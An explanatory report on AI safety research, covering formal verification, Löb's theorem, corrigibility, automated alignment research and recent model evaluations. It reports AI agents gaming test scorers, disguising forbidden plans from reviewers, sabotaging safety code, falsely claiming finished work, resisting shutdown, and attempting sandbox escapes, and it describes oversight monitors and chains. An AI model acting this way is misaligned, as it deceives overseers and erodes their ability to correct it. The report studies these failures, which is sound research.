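The most ambitious public attempt to build guaranteed safe AI has moved away from its original goal. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for a programme designed and directed by David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 proposal. He wanted to use frontier AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would check the actions of other AI systems in areas such as energy and medicine. If it worked, governments and companies might agree that powerful AI should operate only behind one. Nine research teams began preparing applications. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford,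 2025) describes one team's plan to develop safety specifications for AI that coordinates car chargers, heat pumps and home batteries on the British power grid. Grid operators had not adopted this kind of AI because nobody could guarantee its safety.

In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand that would have trained specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so general-purpose models would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA also dropped its next round of funding for physical applications such as the grid. The plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* acknowledges that this proved false. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that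 timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The programme is due to end in late 2027 and now concentrates on tools that help AI agents write verified software, starting with cybersecurity. By December 2026 ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical programs with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, with a separate team trying to break them. Dalrymple's suggested showpiece is a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, which would limit the damage a hostile AI could do and is much more achievable than a gatekeeper for AI in general. But the money meant for testing whether people can guarantee an AI's own conduct now goes mostly to protecting other software from AI.

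### What the proof leaves out

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof covers the model of the world, not the world itself. Suppose that several families in the street buy hot tubs, and the houses now draw 75 kilowatts. With five cars charging, the load reaches 110 kilowatts and the transformer fails, even though the verifier worked correctly. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), also points out a more fundamental problem, that a proof of safety based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Even perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

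Dalrymple and colleagues put a number on the problem. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. A system that someone has proved safe for n steps will then be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is one in a thousand per day, this is about 69% over a year. If ε is one in a million, it is about 99.96%. The value of ε has to come from experience of the real world, not from the proof, so a guarantee about the model gives only a weaker assurance about the street.

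The specification causes as much trouble as the model. A limit of 100 kilowatts is easy to specify, but "never give harmful advice" is not, because the same advice may help one person and hurt another, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A designer could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to determine what the AI believes. Measurable proxies for harm tend to fail when a system pursues them hard, as the boat race showed, so a more capable planner needs a more accurate specification. Metz observes in *Cyber Defence* that even with ordinary software, designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

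Defenders of the approach reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, as the range for the houses does. They add that every method of making AI safe depends on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator can dispute the figure of 60 kilowatts and a meter can monitor it, whereas nobody can inspect an assumption hidden in training data. This is a good reason to use explicit models, but it does not show that anyone could write an accurate one for a system that advises millions of people.

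Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can only be dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require an accurate model of the world. If so, such models must be possible. But a dangerous AI only needs to understand the world well enough for one plan to succeed, while a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the AI might try. The AI's own model might also be as hard for people to read as the rest of the AI.

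Their most convincing reply is to choose easier specifications. Examples include a computer that nobody can log in to without a valid password, a DNA synthesiser that cannot make any sequence on a list of known pathogens, and AI chips with a built-in time limit. Safety can also be easier to define for a whole machine than for its parts. Nobody can formally define recognising a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anything" is much clearer. Such proofs would be useful even if nobody ever finds a general guarantee, though the synthesiser could still make a new pathogen that is not on the list.

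### Why a system cannot simply vouch for its successor

In all these designs, people build the checker and keep it outside the AI. With recursive self-improvement, an AI would have to approve the next AI. A theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out the simplest version of a plan in which the first AI and every successor follow the same strict rule, to build another AI only after proving it safe.

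Let T be a consistent formal system, a set of axioms and rules of proof that never leads to a contradiction, and suppose that it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Such a system can express statements about its own proofs. Write □P for "T can prove P", and T ⊢ P for the fact that T does prove P. Anyone who relies on T believes that whatever T proves is true, or □P → P for every statement P. Löb showed that T itself can prove this only when it adds nothing:

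If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

If T can prove the statement "if T can prove P, then P is true", then T can prove P. When P is "0 = 1", this means that if T could prove "if T can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent. So a consistent T cannot prove that its own proofs are reliable, even for a statement this simple.

The proof is short. It starts by assuming that T proves □P → P, and relies on a sentence that refers to itself.

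1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T can prove L, then P". Kurt Gödel's methods ensure that such a sentence exists.
2. If T can prove L, it can also prove the equivalent statement "if T can prove L, then P". It can confirm as well that it has proved L, so it can prove P. T can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves □L → □P.
3. By assumption, T proves □P → P. Putting the two together, T proves □L → P.
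4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
5. Since T has proved L, it can prove □L. With step 3, this gives P.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They imagined a parent system that acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe. The parent is considering whether to build a child that uses the same T and follows the same rule.

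1. By reading the child's code, the parent can prove that the child will take an action only if T proves the action safe.
2. To approve the child, the parent has to prove something stronger, that any action the child takes will be safe.
3. The missing link is "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe", and the parent needs it for every action that the child might consider.
4. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove this link for an action only if it can already prove that the action is safe.
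5. If the parent had the link for every action, it could prove every action safe, including opening the floodgates of a dam. Its proofs would then be worthless. Without the link, it has to reject the child, even though the child reasons exactly as it does.

The parent can still accept any particular proof the child shows it, because it can check each line, but it cannot approve in advance all the proofs the child will find later. This is a serious restriction, because the point of building a cleverer successor is to have it work out things the parent has not.

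One way around the obstacle is to give the parent stronger axioms than the child. A parent that uses T plus the axiom "whatever T proves is true" can approve a child that uses plain T. But the child has no such axiom about T, so it can approve only a still weaker successor. If the first system has ten extra layers of axioms, its successors are down to plain T after ten generations. The researcher Benja Fallenstein found a way to delay this loss. Roughly, every generation uses the same axioms, which refer to an unspecified whole number, and each generation trusts its successor only for the next number down. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this method but did not regard it as a full solution.

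Another approach gives up the original aim of a guarantee and accepts a degree of confidence instead. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before they have been proved or refuted. Over time it learns to rely on its own later estimates, which are better informed, much as a person might trust tomorrow's weather forecast without knowing what it will be. The procedure is far too slow to use in practice.

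A parent can avoid the obstacle completely if its child settles each question by a short calculation instead of searching for proofs. In the street, the child would add up the worst-case load and compare it with 100. The parent can prove that this calculation is always right without assuming that everything T proves is true. This works only for properties simple enough to calculate, and the parent must also prove that no later generation will remove the check. Gumbau Mezquita argues that more general methods give up fast checking or exactness.

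Löb's theorem is less of a barrier to present-day AI than it may sound. Current models do not look for a proof before they act, and developers decide whether to release the next model mainly by testing it. People can also approve a system using axioms stronger than its own, if they are willing to trust those axioms. Anyone who relies on a Lean proof already does something similar by trusting Lean's axioms and the small program that checks the proof. The theorem does rule out a self-improving system that takes nothing on trust and passes its standard of proof to every successor without weakening it.

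### Building a system that accepts correction

Since specifications and models may contain mistakes, people will want to be able to stop an AI and change it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the usual term for an AI that allows this. An AI is corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though its goal would normally give it a reason to resist. They wanted such an AI to tolerate being shut down, to avoid deceiving or manipulating its makers, to repair its safety mechanisms or at least report that they have broken, and to make sure that any system it builds is corrigible too.

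It is hard to design an AI that accepts being switched off, because most goals are easier to achieve while switched on. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for a normal day's packing and nothing if someone presses its stop button. Blocking the button is then worth up to 10 points to it. If the designers instead award 20 points for being stopped, the robot has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening the staff.

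Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, had proposed making the two outcomes worth exactly the same to the robot. If the robot gets 10 points whether or not anyone presses the button, it gains nothing by blocking the button or by provoking someone to use it. But it also has no reason to maintain the button or to put one in any robot it builds. If the cable frays and a repair would take time away from packing, the robot does best to leave it broken. Soares and colleagues examined several versions of this idea, found none that met all their requirements, and left the problem open.

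### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues, describes a machine with no fixed goal of its own. It tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is, so the person's decision to switch it off gives it useful information.

Suppose an AI assistant could reorganise a company's files. The change has a 0.6 probability of benefiting the company, worth +10, and a 0.4 probability of disrupting everyone's work, worth −20. The assistant can go ahead, switch itself off, or defer to a manager, who will either allow the change or switch the assistant off.

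| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | nothing happens | 0 |
| Defer to a manager who is always right | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a manager who errs a fifth of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 | 3.2 |

Deferring is best because the manager blocks most of the bad changes and allows most of the good ones. The assistant knows so little that even a manager who makes the wrong decision a fifth of the time is worth consulting.

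The result changes if the assistant is certain that the reorganisation is worth +10. Going ahead then gives 10, while deferring to the fallible manager gives only 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the manager would wrongly stop a good change a fifth of the time. The assistant therefore does not defer. With a perfect manager, both choices would give 10, and the assistant would have no reason to prefer either.

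This does not require complete certainty. If p is the probability that the change is good, going ahead is worth 30p − 20 and deferring to the fallible manager is worth 12p − 4. Deferring is the best choice only when p is between one third and eight ninths. The assistant should switch itself off if p is lower and ignore the manager if p is higher.

Ignoring the manager is harmless, and even helpful, if the assistant's confidence is justified. But if the assistant is certain and the true probability is still 0.6, it will go ahead and produce an average result of −2, when deferring would have produced 3.2. Ryan Carey made a related point in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), showing that a machine of this type can lose its reason to accept shutdown if its designers make a mistake in its starting beliefs or in its model of the person. An off switch is most useful when designers have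 made mistakes, so it should keep working in those cases.

Carey's title refers to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a broader game in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a verifier could check whether a machine behaves well in such a game. They admit that the world model would then have to describe how people's actions reflect what they want, which brings back the difficulties of modelling people.

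The off-switch game shows that a capable machine doesn't have to resist being switched off. If it is suitably uncertain about what people want and treats their decisions as evidence, it has a reason to let them intervene. But developers don't write those properties into frontier models, and a trained model may not weigh expected values at all, let alone hold calibrated beliefs about human wishes. A model that allows people to shut it down may be deferring for the reason in the game, or it may have learned that compliance scores well in training. Models of these two kinds could behave identically in every test and differently in a situation that training never covered.

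## Using AI systems to do the safety research

Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, and people may never figure out how to align a superintelligence without help. Many researchers in and around the leading companies therefore want AI systems to do most of the work. They would build an AI that is good at alignment research, make sure they can rely on it, and use it to make the next AI safe. In experiments during 2026, AI agents outscored human researchers on alignment problems that have a clear measure of success. The main objection is that the hardest parts of alignment have no such measure, so people could approve bad research without realizing it was bad.

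### The hand-over plan

Leike proposed the plan in *alignment mvp* (2022), while working at OpenAI. In business, a minimum viable product (MVP) is the simplest version of a product that is still useful. Here it is an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI. It wouldn't have to be cleverer than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things at once. It also wouldn't need access to the open internet or have to reveal everything it knew, as long as it sometimes said something helpful.

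Leike's main argument is that evaluating an idea is often easier than having one. If an AI produced a million alignment ideas, people would only have to recognise the best of them. And if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI help, they can't adopt good proposals from human researchers either.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the plan from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes it in more detail, roughly as follows.

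1. People build Agent 0, an AI that can write code, run experiments and look for flaws in other models. They check that it is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Agent 0 and human researchers work out how to align Agent 1, which is slightly more capable. They assemble their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
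3. If the evidence is good enough, Agent 1 goes to work and helps with the research on Agent 2.
4. People hand over more of the work each time. Eventually they review results and decide where to spend money, much as a funding body does with the scientists it supports.
5. Once the agents are better than people at every relevant task, they take over the main responsibility for the research.

Developers hope that each agent will be clever enough to deal with its immediate successor, even if people could not. Löb's theorem rules out a chain in which each agent approves the next by proof under one unchanging standard, so the plan relies on evidence, which can offer assurance but not proof.

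In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that using AI to do safety research is at least as promising as relying on people alone. He reasons that an aligned AI researcher is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and that it might succeed where people would have failed. He also thinks people may have little choice, because if AI speeds up work on capability while a few slow human researchers do all the work on safety, those researchers will run out of time. He sees "a real shot" at automating the research safely, but many ways to fail.

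### How small risks build up

A chain of hand-overs is less reliable than any single hand-over. If each one independently has a 95% chance of producing a safe successor, the chance that the first ten all succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

| Chance that one hand-over succeeds | All of 5 succeed | All of 10 succeed | All of 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
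| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

Each hand-over would need to be about 99.5% reliable for all ten to have a 95% chance of succeeding. Nobody knows the true reliability, and it probably wouldn't stay constant. It might rise as the agents learn more about alignment, or fall as their work becomes harder for people to follow.

People could also stop and try again if they noticed that a hand-over had gone wrong, so what matters is the chance of an unnoticed failure. Such a failure could spoil everything that follows because if Agent 3, for example, is scheming, it will help produce the evidence that Agent 4 is safe.

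### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

A superintelligence would be more capable than the people supervising it. Researchers can't test that situation directly, so they study a substitute called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model trains a stronger one. The weak model labels examples, getting some of them wrong, and the strong model learns from those labels.

The strong model can outperform its teacher. It may already have learned the task well in earlier training, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task to do. Similarly, an experienced baker can make a good cake from a recipe full of misprints.

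Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the best possible score is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

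In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a stronger model with a weaker one as its teacher. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score for performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23.

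They then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same problem. Each copy had its own workspace and a vague suggestion about where to start. The agents chose their own ideas, ran the experiments, posted their findings on a shared forum and sent their results to a server that returned a score. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached a PGR of 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), this cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

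One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.75, uses the strong model's internal representations to find examples that the model treats as similar. A label is probably right if most similar examples share it, and probably a mistake by the weak teacher if they don't. The method combines this check with a few other signals, then trains the strong model on the more trustworthy half of the examples.

The comparison with people is uneven. Two people working eight hours a day would have worked for about 112 hours, not 800. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts, which let them gradually adapt their methods to the test. Wen and colleagues admit that the test had in effect become part of the development process.

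Performance on other tasks is therefore better evidence. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about double the human result. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

The researchers had less success with a full-scale model. They tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's training systems, and it improved the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the fuller account describes it as one of the best and reports that its PGR was originally 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the method too crudely. A single attempt does not settle whether other methods would transfer, though the researchers also found that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the particular models and data.

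The agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. They caught and disqualified the entries, but when they tried to block the tricks, the agents found new ones.

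Even a genuine PGR of 0.97 would not show which mistakes remain. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) compares four ways of training a strong model from weak supervision, using two collections of human judgements about safe and helpful answers. It finds that the strong model can become confidently wrong on the examples the weak model is bad at judging. A good average could hide these errors, and a superintelligence that was wrong only where people could not tell would be a serious problem. The study suggests monitoring how much the strong model's confidence varies, as a possible early warning.

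### Repairing ten known failures

Agents can also work on alignment failures that developers already know about. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that starts from one example of bad behaviour, generates many similar cases and trains the model to respond better. The agent cut one small model's failure rate from 68% to 42% on an existing test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It achieved much less with another model, which kept losing general skills during training, so the agent had to use 85% of the training budget to prevent that.

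A much larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, invasions of privacy and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, another AI checked the code for rule-breaking, and the agent trained the model for about half an hour. The agents were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a more capable model.

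Three to five public tests measured each failure. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the appropriate root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to improve on every test. Gains from working on a single test did not carry over to the others.

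Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten failures. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had never seen, and mostly held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through difficult conversations. Most of the agents' ideas were not new. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the published technique of training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

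Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each published on at least one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after a little over six hours on average. On deception, the human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents closed about 85%. However, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

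Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was unfair. Each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. The highest of 150 noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. But cheap trial and error is also the agents' main advantage. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150.

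After the April experiment, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 454* (2026), that the real question was when machines could propose their own research directions effectively. He described proposing directions as the only meaningful role people had played in the work. In the August study, which tested one version of this question, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. People still decided which failures to study and how to measure them, which may be the harder part.

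The hand-over plan eventually requires a weaker AI to align a stronger one, so Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

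This is the closest anyone has come to publicly demonstrating a hand-over, but it was an easy case. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on a broad index of AI capability and Opus 4.8 scores 158, so the model being aligned was barely more capable than the model aligning it. People had already given the early version some alignment training. The agent also worked towards the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extended further training on other tasks.

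Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "Reliably" from the title and added "Well-characterized", which better describes what they tested. They softened other claims too. They first wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a repair worked, but later referred to tests specified in advance. People choose and build those tests, so the results still depend partly on human judgement.

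### Cheating and sabotage

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the August study, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Some made training data that imitated the test, and some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result.

The monitor depended partly on the agents' written reasoning, in which they often stated what they were doing. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but warns that the same method may not work on future models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

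A model that learns to cheat for a better score might also start doing worse things. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. It also began to misbehave in ways it hadn't been trained to, and it sometimes sabotaged the code when the researchers asked it to work on a safety research project. The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the experiment does not indicate how often this would happen in ordinary training. It does suggest that developers can't treat cheating as harmless in a system they plan to use for safety research.

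An AI can also sabotage research by doing less than its best. Carlsmith points out that a scheming AI might hold back good ideas, and that people would not miss ideas they had never seen. Checking the quality of finished research would not reveal this. He thinks it is possible to get useful work even from a scheming AI, but he finds the prospect "quite scary" and would much rather detect or prevent the scheming first.

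### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no AI ever cheats or schemes. They worry that honest research can contain mistakes that both people and AI systems overlook, and that developers would then release a dangerous system while believing it was safe.

The argument depends on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if nobody can state exactly what counts as a good answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. It is difficult to define what a bus looks like, for instance, but people rarely disagree about whether a photograph contains one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when people's judgements of it are systematically wrong.

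Alignment research seems to involve many tasks of this kind. Nobody can safely put a superintelligence in charge of a power grid to find out whether it would abuse the position. Researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on smaller models, and judge how far the results apply to the system they care about. Capability research is easier in this respect, because a developer who wants a model to write better code can test the code by running it.

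People make mistakes on such questions too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval. Suppose that reviewers always check a paper's statistics but seldom ask whether the experiment was suitable. Training would then remove the statistical errors and leave the unsuitable experiments. Leike may be right that most research is easier to judge than to produce, but this kind of training favours the mistakes that reviewers miss.

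An AI may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which tips off the model being tested. More capable agents could produce far more research than people have time to read, and might rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

Models already misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with programming problems that had no solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. For now, reviewers can usually catch such errors because checking whether a program works is easy.

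Researchers can also make mistakes when they combine pieces of evidence that are each sound. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault and each of five checks has a 20% chance of missing it. If the checks are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption and so miss it together, the chance is 20%.

Even a small overlap in the faults that checks miss can make them much less reliable in combination. Suppose five checks each miss 20% of faults. If the checks are independent, the chance that all five miss a fault is about 0.03%. But if 5% of faults are of a kind that none of the checks can detect, and the checks are otherwise independent, that chance rises to about 5%, more than 150 times as high. Testing each check alone would not reveal the overlap, because each would still miss 20% of faults overall. Adding another hundred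 checks of the same kind would barely reduce the 5% chance.

AI-generated evidence is likely to overlap in this way. Copies of one model have the same training and probably the same blind spots, while human researchers at least differ in education and temperament. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each find a new agent safe but all assume the same theory of how models behave. A reader who treated them as independent results would be far too confident. Researchers could measure some of the overlap by planting known faults in a model and recording which checks miss the same ones, but this works only for faults that somebody has thought of.

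Most sciences recover from mistakes because later results expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory contradicted the idea. In alignment, the result that exposes a mistake could be the behaviour of a superintelligence already in use. Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that a safety case could survive extensive human review and still be badly wrong.

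Carlsmith proposes starting with research that people can check. He expects AI to do well on mathematics and on empirical alignment work, which resembles ordinary science. He is more worried about conceptual questions, where people can only think hard about the answer, as in philosophy. Large numbers of reliable AI researchers could then run experiments to test and improve the methods people would use to judge the conceptual work. Anthropic has a similar hope for weak-to-strong supervision. If the agents found a method that worked in many fields, developers could use it to train better judges of fuzzy research.

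The difficulty is confirming that the training has worked. If people can't tell good conceptual research from bad, they can't directly measure whether an AI trained on easier tasks has become good at it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this on questions that somebody can already answer. Non-experts could use AI help to judge work that experts can grade, or an agent could try to reproduce a finished research project that was not in its training data. These tests would provide evidence, but only about questions people have already answered.

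### Can a weaker system supervise a stronger one?

Another response is to make difficult work easier to judge. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. A judge who could not find the flaw in a long argument alone may still recognise it once the other side points it out.

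Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tried to defeat an opponent that was often more capable. In one game the overseer judged a debate, and in another it checked a program for a malicious function that the opponent may have hidden there. The other two were Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a secret killer, and a simulation of an AI escaping from the company that built it.

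They scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings this is 50%. An overseer who is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

In the main debate experiment, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the hidden-code game, by contrast, opponents gained more from extra ability than overseers did, mostly because more of their altered programs worked, not because they had hidden the malicious part better.

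Engels and colleagues then applied these results to a chain in which each approved system oversees the next. Dividing a large jump in ability into smaller steps makes each step safer, but every additional step is another chance to fail. Suppose the system people want to use is 400 points above the best one they trust, ratings in the game rise in line with general ability, and the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage against an equally capable opponent.

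| Steps | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are best here. If the overseer had no advantage in the game, the chance would be 9% with one step and 6% with two. Small steps therefore help only when checking is much easier than deceiving.

Engels and colleagues estimated that, with a gap of 400 points, this kind of chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the hidden-code game and 9.4% in the simulated escape. The chances fell further with larger gaps. For comparison, they cite the American requirement that a nuclear reactor's yearly chance of core damage be below one in 10,000.

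The four games are simple and were played by models that are now old, so the percentages are not forecasts for a real hand-over. A developer could also combine several methods and check the same system many times. But the debate result assumes the debaters really oppose each other, and two capable systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. The more lasting result is that the design of the task matters a great deal. Developers should look for forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the opponent.

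Bowkis and colleagues see a further gap in existing methods. Most of these methods divide a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers like steps in a logical argument. A safety case combines many uncertain, overlapping pieces of evidence, and nobody has a satisfactory way to do that.

### How much people can hand over

Conitzer's objection that full automation is a contradiction in terms applies to the final stage of the plan. Once people have handed the research over to an AI, the whole arrangement is either aligned with humanity or it isn't, and nothing they do afterwards will change that. He allows one possible exception, in which the AI consults faithful simulations of human beings, but nobody can build those today. If developers are going to start recursive self-improvement anyway, he would rather have automated alignment research than not, but he thinks relying on it for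 safety would be a "Hail Mary", a desperate attempt with little chance of success.

Supporters of the plan agree that people have to get the first automated researcher right, but they think this is easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. Carlsmith also separates automating the research from handing it over completely. People could let the AI work at full speed while they reviewed the results, and step in only when they found a problem. Conitzer doubts that people could review the work quickly enough or make such difficult judgements. The two therefore disagree less about full automation than about how long human review would remain useful, and the experiments so far do not settle this.

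The plan might also speed up research that makes AI more capable. Leike acknowledged in 2022 that an AI able to do alignment research could probably do capability research too, and might accelerate it more than alignment research. He thought that capability research would be automated anyway. One reader discussing *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong suggested that capability research may be easier to automate, because developers can judge it by measures such as revenue and can try again after a failure.

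Chen and colleagues give a practical reason to expect the same thing. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each took about half an hour to train. Some future failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. Each attempted repair would then take far longer to test, so alignment research could fall behind even as it continued.

Carlsmith replies that poor evaluation also holds back capability research, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to improve evaluation. He concedes that the improvements might come too late. Even a safe and capable automated researcher would need enough time and computing power to finish its work, so he does not see automation as a substitute for the ability to restrain AI development.

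## How AI systems in use have behaved

No developer can guarantee that a frontier model is safe, so the case for trusting one depends largely on how it and its predecessors have behaved. If models become safer as they become more capable, developers have a reason to keep going. In 2026, newer models misbehaved less often than older ones on many of the developers' own tests, but some of the most capable models broke into real companies' computers.

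### Falling rates of misbehaviour

Much of the evidence for improvement comes from an assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026, after its models had attacked real computers during security tests. The company looked for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing its task. For example, a model told not to attack a software registry might reason that uploading a harmful package there is not really an attack. Anthropic put each model through 60 simulated runs designed to provoke such reasoning, and another AI scored the results from 1 (best) to 10. Most of the models from Claude 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged between 4.5 and 5.9. The newest two, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, averaged 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained them, so it was not simply training them to pass this test.

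Anthropic also gave its models coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. A second test was a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets.

| Model, oldest first | Tried to leave the sandbox | Did something severely harmful in the hacking exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 22% |
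| Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

Apart from Mythos 5, the models became steadily less likely to try to leave the sandbox. In the hacking exercise, however, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 but worse than Opus 4.6, a considerably older model. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact order, because the results depend on details of the automated tester.

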